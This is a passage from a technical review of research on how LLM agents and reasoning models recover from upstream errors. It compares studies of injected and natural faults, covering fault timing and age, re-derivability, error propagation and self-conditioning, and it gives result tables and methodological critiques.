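The faults at these stages differ in content as well as timing, since the lost message contains an instruction in one case and a finished result in another. The scoring may also exaggerate the harm from lost evidence, because on some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if the expected evidence had not reached the deciding agent.

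Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, kept the fault's onset fixed and varied only what later agents could see. Their term "re-derivability" refers to how much of its required information an agent can rebuild from the original problem. In the travel-budget example, an agent can find the £48,000 again if it can reopen the Leeds office's own records, but not from the workbook alone.

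Bu and colleagues had four agents work in sequence on mathematical word problems. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the result and the fourth formatted the answer. Each later agent saw the output of the agent before it, and the researchers varied whether none, one, two or all three of them also saw the original problem. They always injected the fault at the first stage, as a false intermediate step and a wrong answer. They ran every version with and without the fault, on 120 problems with each of four models.

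| Model | Problem hidden, no fault | Problem hidden, fault | Problem shown to all, no fault | Problem shown to all, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

The result is clearest for Phi-4, where showing the problem again raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and made almost no difference without it. Qwen3-14B's result is harder to interpret because showing the later agents the problem again helped them a lot even without the fault. The extra gain under the fault was 9.2 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 20.8. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, the extra gain was clearly above zero for all four models. Llama-3.1-8B did so badly without the fault that the fault didn't detectably lower its accuracy, so its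 results provide little evidence about recovery.

Showing the problem to the agent immediately after the fault helped most. When the problem was hidden from every agent, Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy. Showing it to the second agent alone raised this to 76%, and showing it to the third and fourth as well did not raise it further.

Bu and colleagues tested whether the content of the problem mattered, and not just the length of the prompt, by replacing the problem's words with blanks. This kept the number of word positions the same. With every word blank, Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the fault was 22% of its fault-free accuracy with the whole problem visible. The share rose steadily as more words became visible and reached 69% with the whole problem visible.

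Adding an agent to inspect the work also helped little unless that agent could see the original problem. Inspectors that saw the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points across the four models, while those that didn't changed no outcomes for the two Qwen models. Passing on everything the earlier agents had written did not make up for leaving out the problem, because that record contained the fault.

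However, the word "decides" in the title is too strong. When every later agent could see the whole problem and could have solved it from scratch, the fault still lowered the scores of the two Qwen models and Phi-4 by 23 to 27 points. The experiment also used only one kind of fault, at one stage, with fairly small models whose reasoning mode was off. Common agent software seldom restricts each agent to its predecessor's output as strictly as the experiment did.

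### Two conflicting results on written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering also works in steps. Two studies of such reasoning seem to reach opposite conclusions about how a fault's timing affects recovery. The models in both studies had no tools, so they could consult only the question and their own text.

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) injected faults into correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model Qwen2.5-7B continue from there. They either changed a number slightly or replaced an arithmetic operation with its inverse, such as plus with minus. The paper is better known as ASCoT, the name of its correction method.

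| Fault | Steps in the solution | Faulty step | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 4 | 2 | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| Changed number | 4 | 3 | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| Changed number | 4 | 4 | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| Inverse operation | 2 | 2 | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |
| Inverse operation | 3 | 2 | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
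| Inverse operation | 3 | 3 | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |

The fault did the most harm in the last step. But an appendix to the same paper makes the results for changed numbers doubtful. It gives drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that position hardly matters. These figures and the main results can't both describe the same test. For inverse operations, both the appendix and the main results show that later faults do more harm.

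In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the first step is critical for models trained to reason at length. They used problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They counted everything up to the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because models often use that word when they change their approach, so a first step can be a complete attempt at the problem.

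Liao and colleagues' best-known figure comes from natural errors. They made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer straight after its first step, then compared this answer with the one it gave after its full reasoning. When the early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40 points lower on average than when it was right. This is a correlation, and difficulty could explain part of it, because the model is more likely to get both answers wrong on a hard problem. The gap remained between 33 and 43 points when they grouped the problems by difficulty, but the three groups were broad, so difficulty could still vary within each.

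They also tested injected faults. They took the model's own correct summary of a finished solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the number by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They placed this text at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. Accuracy was 28.5% with the changed number and 94.8% with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 37.0% and 71.4%, respectively.

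The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither compares a fault in the first step with one in the last, because Zhang and colleagues report no result for step 1 and Liao and colleagues altered only the first step. The "first step" in Liao and colleagues' study, once altered, was also a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, so its content resembles a mistake in the last step of a school problem much more than a misreading at the beginning. Both experiments found that a model has great difficulty rejecting a wrong result at the end of otherwise sound work.

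The work left after the fault accounts for the rest of the pattern in the school problems. A fault in step 2 lowered scores by 44.0 points when the solution had two steps, but by only 17.9 when it had three. After the last step, the model only has to state its answer, while after an earlier one it still has calculations to write out and may notice that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the late losses to growing commitment to a line of reasoning, but their experiment can't separate the effect of commitment from that of having no work left.

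The same explanation doesn't fit the experiment with the altered AIME solutions. Those models could see the whole question and write up to 32,768 tokens, enough to redo the work, but they seldom corrected the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 tokens after the wrong result and was still right only 37.0% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote about 1,100, only slightly more than after a correct result.

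The cone problem shows the same failure on a small scale, since the model accepted a wrong value one turn after deriving the correct one. The same failure occurred in the word-problem agents that passed on a wrong answer even though they could see the whole problem. Being able to check or redo the work makes recovery possible, but the agent also needs some reason to doubt the current result.

Early errors lowered models' scores much less when they were not disguised as nearly finished solutions. Liao and colleagues built a second test from 53 competition problems, each with a natural first step that had led to a wrong answer. They kept only first steps from which two DeepSeek models had failed to reach the right answer. Most of the eight models they tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower than when they started from the question alone, a difference of about two to six problems. The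 largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. Although these early errors were chosen for being hard to recover from, the drops were far smaller than the 40 points in the correlation.

The phone results remain the hardest to explain by the chance to redo work. An agent that makes an early error usually has more steps left to repair it than one that makes a late error, and it can still look at every screen. If the chance to redo work mattered most, early errors should have done less harm, but they lowered success by 8.76 points, compared with 3.41 for late errors. The early errors may have been more serious, or the agents may have had lower success rates even without errors on the tasks where late errors occurred. Replaying the same error at several points of the same phone task would help separate these possibilities.

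## How recovery changes as more work is built on the fault

The phone tests covered only errors at fault age 0. In longer runs, an agent often keeps working without noticing an error. It may write a wrong value to a file or database, read it back ten steps later and calculate other values from it. Once the agent discovers the mistake, it has to find the source and correct everything that came from it. The experiments that vary fault age don't show a steady decline in recovery, although this extra work is a good reason to expect recovery to get harder as fault age increases.

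### How one wrong value spreads

In the travel-budget example, suppose the agent enters £84,000 instead of £48,000 for Leeds at step 10, then over the next 20 steps types every result into the workbook as a plain number.

| Step | Action | New wrong items | Wrong items so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Enters the Leeds figure | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Adds up the northern offices, including Leeds | 1 | 2 |
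| 12 | Adds up the southern offices | 0 | 2 |
| 13 | Calculates the company total | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | Calculates the average per office | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | Reads the company's travel policy | 0 | 4 |
| 16–25 | Calculates each office's share of the company total | 10 | 14 |
| 26 | Compares Leeds with last year | 1 | 15 |
| 27 | Compares the company total with last year | 1 | 16 |
| 28 | Compares London with last year | 0 | 16 |
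| 29 | Writes a note that names Leeds, wrongly, as the biggest spender | 1 | 17 |
| 30 | Copies the office figures into the proposal | 1 | 18 |

The agent has one item to repair at fault age 0, 4 at fault age 5, and 18 at fault age 20. The number depends on what each step uses, so it doesn't grow in proportion to fault age. Steps 12, 15 and 28 add no items to repair, but the error in the company total makes the shares of all ten offices wrong, even though nine of them have correct spending figures.

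The amount of work to redo also depends on how the agent stores its results, so it can differ greatly between two faults of the same age. If the agent had entered formulas instead of plain numbers, correcting the Leeds figure would have updated 15 of the other 17 items automatically. Only the note and the copied figure in the proposal would have needed separate repairs.

The agent also has to find the cause, which may be more than one step back from the symptom it notices. Suppose it notices that London's share looks too low. It has to trace that share back to the company total and then to the Leeds figure, then forward to everything else the figure affected. If it corrects only London's share, the other 17 items stay wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this as a common failure in long runs, where agents make local fixes as the work becomes more complex instead of rechecking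 the assumptions behind it.

An agent may have the right value but fail to update the results that depend on it. *StateGuard* (2026) describes an agent that was calculating the return on an investment in a company. When the task revised the company's cost of goods, the agent kept reusing results based on the old cost, and the error reached the final answer. The old cost was not a mistake when the agent first used it, but the results based on it still had to be recalculated, as they would after a wrong figure was corrected. The StateGuard software links each result to its inputs, so it can show the agent which results to recalculate when an input changes.

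*From Trace to Fix* (2026) describes a natural error in which the cause, the symptom and the thing to repair were all different. An agent was recovering a database when one of its commands succeeded but silently removed a log of recent changes, including records the agent needed later. The next commands ran normally, and the run failed only long afterwards. The final error message didn't show which records were missing, and starting again would have thrown away work that was still good.

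Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, measured how errors spread in artificial tasks where they knew which earlier results each step used. In one kind of task, each step added two earlier results, but the harness showed the model only the most recent ones, so the fault was a missing value rather than a false one. In one run of 64 steps, the model gave 45 wrong answers, 19 because it lacked a result it needed and 26 because it used an earlier wrong answer. None came from a separate arithmetic mistake. Addition passes on almost any error, but in tasks where each step took the larger of two results, a missing value sometimes made no difference.

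Mehrotra and colleagues also counted how much work it takes to rebuild a missing result. The agent may first have to rebuild the results that went into it, and the results that went into those. They call this set the recovery cone. Rebuilding took an average of 13.0 calculations when the results formed a simple chain and 45.3 when they branched heavily, provided the agent kept each rebuilt result for reuse. In 88 trials, the model chose which results to read and the harness did the arithmetic. The model succeeded in 69 of them, always with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19, it made no unnecessary reads but stopped before it had rebuilt the result.

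*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) compared recent errors with errors that had already spread. It used both natural and injected errors in tasks with simulated tools, where an agent can make several tool calls in each round. The error was in the latest round in the easier set, while in the harder set errors had carried over into later rounds or new errors had followed. The scoring covered whether the model identified the later steps that an error affected and repaired them along with the original mistake. All 17 model configurations averaged lower on the harder set, by 1.0 to 6.7 points out of 100. Some of this drop may come from the additional errors rather than the age of the first one.

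### Agents that take over their own failed runs

CUA-Recovery, a desktop benchmark by Hu and colleagues, is the most direct test of fault age. It uses natural errors that six agents made while working on a fictional office manager's computer, with up to 17 applications such as email, banking and online shopping.

To make errors spread, they joined short tasks into longer ones, so that the agent had to use earlier steps to find a value that the user would otherwise have stated. They ran each combined task in advance and recorded the correct value at every step. This record let them trace each of 619 failed runs to its root cause, defined as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. Experts then repaired any unrelated mistakes before that point, leaving exactly one root cause in the history.

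In one run, the agent EvoCUA-32B had to order trophies for an awards ceremony. The document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine, set the quantity to nine and placed the order. Wrong decisions and misreadings like this one were more common than misplaced clicks or typing errors, which made up 19.1% of root causes. The median delay before an error became explicit was 17 steps, and in 60% of the runs where the error became explicit, it did so only at the final step.

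Hu and colleagues replayed each failed run up to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. They kept a replay only if it reproduced the recorded state, which gave them 2,250 states from 100 tasks. Each agent then took over states from its own failures. It received the task and the earlier history but no warning, and had up to 100 further steps no matter how late it took over.

To measure awareness, a language model read the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover and judged whether the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work. The Rubric Score gives partial credit for each item on the task's checklist that the work satisfied. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent completed in at least one of three attempts. The table shows awareness and Pass@3, with fault age at takeover in the columns.

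| Agent and measure | 0 steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, aware | 20.1% | 26.7% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 16.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT 5.5, Pass@3 | 20.1% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, aware | 18.9% | 44.0% | 39.1% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Pass@3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3, aware | 13.9% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
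| Kimi-K3, Pass@3 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B, aware | 24.7% | 28.3% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 32.7% | 21.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B, Pass@3 | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| States from all six agents | 602 | 443 | 373 | 328 | 273 | 231 |

Recovery was rare no matter how many steps had passed since the mistake, but it did not become steadily rarer as more steps passed. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 all had their highest completion rates 20 steps after the mistake. Only EvoCUA-32B's rate fell almost steadily.

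The curves for the three strongest agents are based on very few cases. Of the 2,250 states, 69 came from GPT 5.5, 139 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 175 from Kimi-K3, spread over six depths. The fall in Claude's completion rate from 7.7% to zero may represent only one or two tasks. It is also unclear how Hu and colleagues averaged the results, because GPT 5.5's rate of 20.1% can't be a simple share of 69 or fewer states. The three weaker agents supplied 571 to 683 states each, and all of them did best at fault age 0. EvoCUA-32B's completion rate fell from 6.4% at fault age 0 to 2.3% at fault age 25. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B completed about 1% of tasks at fault age 0 and none later. These curves, which are based on more cases, are therefore more consistent with a decline, although their starting rates are so low that they could not fall much.

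Agents' awareness of the error and their task completion rate often changed in opposite directions. Between fault ages 0 and 15, EvoCUA-32B's awareness rose from 24.7% to 30.4% while its completion rate fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most errors at fault age 5 but completed no tasks there. Hu and colleagues suggest that as an error spreads, its effects become easier to see but its origin becomes harder to see. By fault age 25, the screenshot of the original mistake is no longer among the 20 that the agent can see. This may explain why GPT 5.5 and Claude noticed more errors at fault age 25 than at 20 but completed fewer tasks. Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, however, did worse on all three measures over that interval.

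Hu and colleagues also compared individual runs in which the agent noticed the problem with runs in which it didn't. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% for aware runs and 12.2% for unaware ones. (A program checked these runs one at a time, so the rates aren't comparable with Pass@3.) Every agent succeeded more often in its aware runs, but by at most 6.3 percentage points. Awareness may not have caused even this small difference, because an obvious error may also be easy to repair. In most of the aware runs, the agent left the affected data as it was or repaired only some of the consequences. The comparison also counted a run as unaware if the agent first noticed the problem after its third passage of reasoning, which may have narrowed the gap.

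The low completion rates don't measure how much damage the errors did, because there are no matching continuations from just before the root cause to compare them with. Each agent worked only on tasks it had already failed, and some of these may have been too hard for it even without the errors.

### Different cases at each fault age

The number of states falls from 602 at fault age 0 to 231 at fault age 25 because Hu and colleagues left out a takeover point if the failed run had ended or the error had become explicit by then. An error that produced an obvious symptom after three steps is therefore in the group at fault age 0 but in none of the later groups. Every failure in the last group had stayed hidden for at least 25 steps.

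So the difference between two columns of the table does not measure the effect of letting an error age. Kimi-K3's rise from 11.8% to 23.1% between fault ages 15 and 20 may have occurred because the harder failures dropped out, rather than because five more steps made its errors easier to repair. EvoCUA-32B's decline may also reflect which failures dropped out. If errors that surface quickly are easier to repair, removing them would lower the later scores even if ageing had no effect.

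Hu and colleagues could partly solve this problem with their existing data by comparing results at all six depths for only the failures that reach fault age 25. Each error would then serve as its own control, though the result would apply only to long-hidden errors. The comparison would still not separate the effect of dependent work from that of a longer history. A longer history also contains more of the agent's own mistakes, which may make further mistakes more likely (self-conditioning).

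Comparisons between two agents at the same depth are sounder, because both can start from identical states. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of successful recovery and tested it on the original model's failures. Training raised awareness by 13.4 to 16.5 points at every depth. Completion rose from 1.2% to 4.7% at fault age 0 but stayed at zero at fault ages 20 and 25. The trained model still made more progress at those two ages, with Rubric Scores of 13.8% and 14.3%, compared with 4.6% and 3.9% for the original model. On Kimi-K3's failures, the trained model completed more tasks than Kimi-K3 up to fault age 10 (16.6% against 11.6% at fault age 0), but fewer at fault age 20 (15.2% against 23.1%).

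### Repairing the same fault sooner or later

Keeping the faults the same and varying when the repair comes also avoids the changing mix of cases. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They injected one fault into each run. A quarter of the way through, the harness showed the model, Qwen3-14B, an observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. In what they call a refresh, the harness then took a new observation and showed it to the model after 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions. They compared each refreshed run with one that continued from the same point without a refresh.

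The experiment used 93 tasks that the model had completed without interference. An immediate refresh raised success by 7.5 points when the observation was out of date but lowered it by 6.5 points when there was no fault, so even a check that looks harmless can make a good run fail. The difference between these two effects was 14.0 points. When the refresh was delayed by 1, 2 and 4 actions, the difference was 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points. On a second set of 89 tasks, it ranged from 9.0 to 14.6 points.

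The refresh therefore didn't become less useful over these four actions, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the immediate refresh runs from 2.2 to 24.7 points, so a moderate decline is still possible. Four actions is also a short delay, so the model may have had little time to build anything on the fault. The fault changed only what the model saw, not the simulated house.

Results on a separate set of 67 tasks also cast doubt on whether the refresh worked by correcting the false information. A refresh after four actions raised success by 13.4 percentage points. When the harness checked the surroundings but hid the result from the model, success still rose by 10.5 points. Eight of the ten tasks rescued by the full refresh also succeeded with the result hidden. Asking the model to replan from what it already had raised success by only 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore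 didn't require the model to see the correct information, and Xiao and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish what caused it.

In the same simulation, *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily natural errors could be repaired. A planning program calculated the shortest series of actions that would complete the task from any situation. The paper calls an action a pivotal mistake if it makes this series longer or the task impossible, as when the agent picks up a tomato instead of the egg it needs. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of these failures contained a pivotal mistake. Across three Qwen3 models, the first pivotal mistake in such runs typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30, and the models then used another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

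The researchers went back to the first pivotal mistake in each of the 72 runs, changed one thing and let Qwen3-8B continue. The planning program supplied the correct actions.

| Change to the run | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.2% | 3.8–13.0% |
| Model chooses again at the turn of the mistake | 6.9% | 2.4–12.2% |
| Correct action replaces the mistake | 59.0% | 48.3–69.8% |
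| Mistake stays, correct actions on the next two turns | 58.3% | 47.6–69.1% |
| Mistake stays, correct actions on the next three turns | 62.2% | 51.4–72.9% |
| Mistake stays, one correct action at a random later turn | 17.2% | 8.3–27.5% |

Repairing the mistake immediately worked about as well as preventing it. Retrying without help was no use, because the model nearly always made the same choice again.

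The last row isn't a fair measure of how much harder repair becomes as a fault ages, because the late repair consisted of one correct action and the immediate repairs consisted of two or three. The late repair also came at a turn where the model's own action had not set the task back, so the correct action may have changed little. This row covers only the 51 runs in which the randomly chosen turn came after the mistake. A shortage of turns is a less likely explanation for the late repair's lower success rate, since replacing the mistake itself led to success in 57% to 63% of cases whether the mistake came early, midway or late. To isolate the effect of fault age, an experimenter could supply the same two correct actions 1, 5 and 10 turns after the mistake.

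He, Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to recover, using actions a larger model suggested after each mistake. When they replayed the 72 mistakes without help, the untrained model completed the task 8.3% of the time and the trained model 72.7%. A model of that size could therefore repair most of the mistakes. Hu and colleagues' trained model gained much less, but its tasks were longer and involved many applications. The household tasks needed only five or six more actions after the mistake if the agent chose well. The two results don't show how much of the difference is due to fault age.

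### How long errors stay hidden in programming runs

Zhao and colleagues examined natural errors in 1,794 programming agent runs, 1,184 of which failed. The runs covered 89 tasks, seven models and three harnesses. For each failed run, human annotators marked the decisive error, the "lock-in" after which no repair succeeded, and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted these labels for the annotators to check.

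The median decisive error came at step 7 of runs with a median length of 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12, and the median first visible sign came at about step 16. Within individual runs, agents had a median of only one step to repair the error before lock-in, fewer than the five steps between the two medians. This gap was zero in 39% of the runs and longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

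One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right folder and began building the site elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues place the lock-in at step 6. The first visible sign of the fault came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its finished work to the repository and learned it wasn't in one.

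This example shows a limit of the lock-in measure. At step 23 the agent could perhaps still have moved the finished pages into the repository. Zhao and colleagues also marked lock-in only in runs that failed, so the median gap of one step does not estimate how quickly errors become impossible to repair.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, typically within five steps. Unsuccessful attempts at recovery typically lasted 12 steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis when a repair takes much longer than usual. This is sensible, but the shorter repairs may have involved easier errors.

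Agents wasted especially many steps when they misdiagnosed the problem. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its time after lock-in on often plausible repairs for the wrong cause. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents took after lock-in, and the typical one continued for another 21 steps.

Visible signs of trouble were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents acted on at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Part of this gap arises because Zhao and colleagues counted responses across the whole run for successful runs, which have no lock-in, but only the steps before lock-in for failed runs.

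### Finding an early cause after the run has failed

An early cause can be hard to identify even with the complete record of a failed run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 naturally occurring failed runs from the agent systems Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. Experts marked the step that decided each failure. If a later part of the system was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the experts marked the missed check instead of the original mistake.

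A separate diagnostic agent then had to find the marked step. Even with the full record of the run and the task's correct answer, it found the step in only 30.3% of the runs. The table shows roughly how its accuracy depended on the step's position.

| System | First third of the run | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 8% | 19% | 52% |
| Captain-Agent | Little change | Little change | Little change |
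| SWE-Agent | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern in Magentic-One comes from its long cycles of exploring and replanning. A bad division of the task at the start may not become visible until several later attempts have failed, while a late error often leaves a direct contradiction in the record. However, most of Magentic-One's 91 failures had early causes, so the 52% is based on few runs. The other two systems show no similar pattern, which suggests that early causes are not always harder to find.

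Removing information made the diagnosis less accurate. Without the correct answer, the diagnostic agent found the right step in 26.1% of the runs. When it had the answer but could see only the output of each part of the system, not the instructions and data that part had received, its accuracy was 17%. An agent that is still working on its task usually doesn't have the correct answer, and the harness may already have removed part of its early history.

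## What a longer history does to the agent's ability to recover

To trace an old mistake, an agent depends on the text that the harness sends it and on whatever it can still look up. As the run goes on, that text gets longer and contains more mistakes that the model may repeat. Once the harness starts to shorten the text, evidence about the fault may disappear. Each of these effects can increase with both onset and fault age, but for different reasons.

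| | Later onset, same fault age | Same onset, greater fault age |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the history | More steps before the fault | More steps after the fault |
| Errors in the history | More unrelated earlier mistakes | More results based on the fault |
| Evidence out of view | Sources the agent read early in the run | The record of the fault itself |

Suppose the harness in the travel-budget example shows the agent only its latest 20 steps, much as the desktop agents in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* see only their latest 20 screenshots. If the agent reads the Leeds office's figure and mistypes it at step 10, both the correct £48,000 and the wrong entry are out of view after step 30. If it instead reads the figure at step 10 and enters it incorrectly at step 55, the wrong entry is still in view at the last check, but the correct figure went out of view long before the agent made the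 mistake.

### Errors in the history make new errors more likely

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of length from that of errors. It used a task so simple that a model can't fail for lack of knowledge or a plan. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −32, the right answer is 25.

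In one test, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They had difficulty doing both while keeping track of the total.

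The model's chance of error rose as the run went on, though even a small, constant chance would spoil most long runs. To find out why it rose, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With only correct answers in the history, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. If accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, the errors had to be the cause, because the length of the history stayed the same.

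Accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as more of its answers were wrong. Larger models coped better with length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so size did not prevent this self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

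The experiment doesn't measure recovery, because it counts an answer as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that noticed an old mistake and restored the true total would be marked wrong. The result still matters for recovery because a repair often takes several correct steps, and each is harder to get right if earlier errors make new ones more likely.

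Letting the model reason before each answer worked best of the remedies Sinha and colleagues tried. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results rather than likely text. Another possible reason is that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Gemma3 models, which were only told to think step by step, still made more errors when their history contained errors.

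Telling the models to recheck the total in every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, and the shorter this sliding window was, the better Gemma3-12B did. But the task suits a short window unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. If that total is wrong, a short window also removes the earlier words the model could use to recalculate it.

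The evidence for self-conditioning is weaker in more realistic agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. The errors occurred naturally, and there were no matched runs in which the earlier mistakes had been corrected, so it isn't clear that those mistakes caused the later ones.

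### Wrong attempts at the same problem

Reasoning protects a model less when the error in the history is a failed attempt at the problem the model still has to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. The table shows some of the results on 2024 AIME problems.

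| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

These figures come from only ten problems, which the models attempted 16 times each. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The models still differed widely. Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro at most four.

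Both studies tested Qwen3 models with reasoning, so the different results probably come from the tasks. In the running sum, each new word is a new question, and the model can ignore its older answers. In the other task, the wrong text is an answer to the question the model is still working on. Recovering from a fault is more like the second task, because the agent has to reconsider something it has already done.

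Cheng and colleagues told the model that the earlier attempt was incorrect and warned against copying it, but accuracy still fell on most tasks. In a number puzzle where they could compare solutions, the new solutions still resembled the wrong attempt more closely in structure than solutions written from scratch did.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in some well-known commercial models. They inserted the same wrong answer into five earlier turns of a conversation, as though the model had given it each time, and then asked the question again. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 36% on programming problems and 37% on geometry problems. For three small open models, the loss was 10% to 42% after one wrong turn and 24% to 62% after five. Each added wrong turn also lengthens the history, so this increase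 combines both effects.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost at most 7.5 points in Cheng and colleagues' tests. They showed it no more than two wrong attempts and told it to check them, while Nam and colleagues repeated the mistake five times and limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens. How much a wrong history harms a model may therefore depend on whether the model is told to check it and has enough reasoning tokens to do so. Neither study gave the models tools, so unlike most agents, they couldn't run a test that would expose the mistake.

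### Separating bad inputs from worse performance

An agent's accuracy may fall late in a run because it uses its tools less well, or because it uses them properly on values that are already wrong. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the second effect, which it calls propagation. In its tasks, each tool turns one number into another by a formula the model can't see. The model has to call one tool next if the result is even and another if it is odd, so one wrong choice changes every later number.

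They ran each task in two ways. In one, the model saw a correct history before every step, even if it had made a mistake earlier. In the other, it continued from its own calls, including its natural errors. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over all steps for each task length.

| Steps in the task | Correct history (p) | Own history (g) | Share of accuracy lost (1 − g/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
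| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

With a correct history, the model has no earlier mistakes to build on, so the fall in accuracy from 70.0% to 54.3% shows the effect of task length alone. The gap between the two columns in each row shows the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes. In eight-step tasks, those mistakes reduced accuracy by 68% relative to its level with a correct history.

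Most of this loss follows from the scoring, so it isn't evidence of very strong self-conditioning. A call counts as correct only if it matches the one in the error-free run. After a wrong choice, the model has a different number and can't work out the expected one because the formulas are hidden. Later calls could then match only by coincidence, and none of the 869 calls that followed an error did. The test therefore can't detect recovery, as Noorain and colleagues point out.

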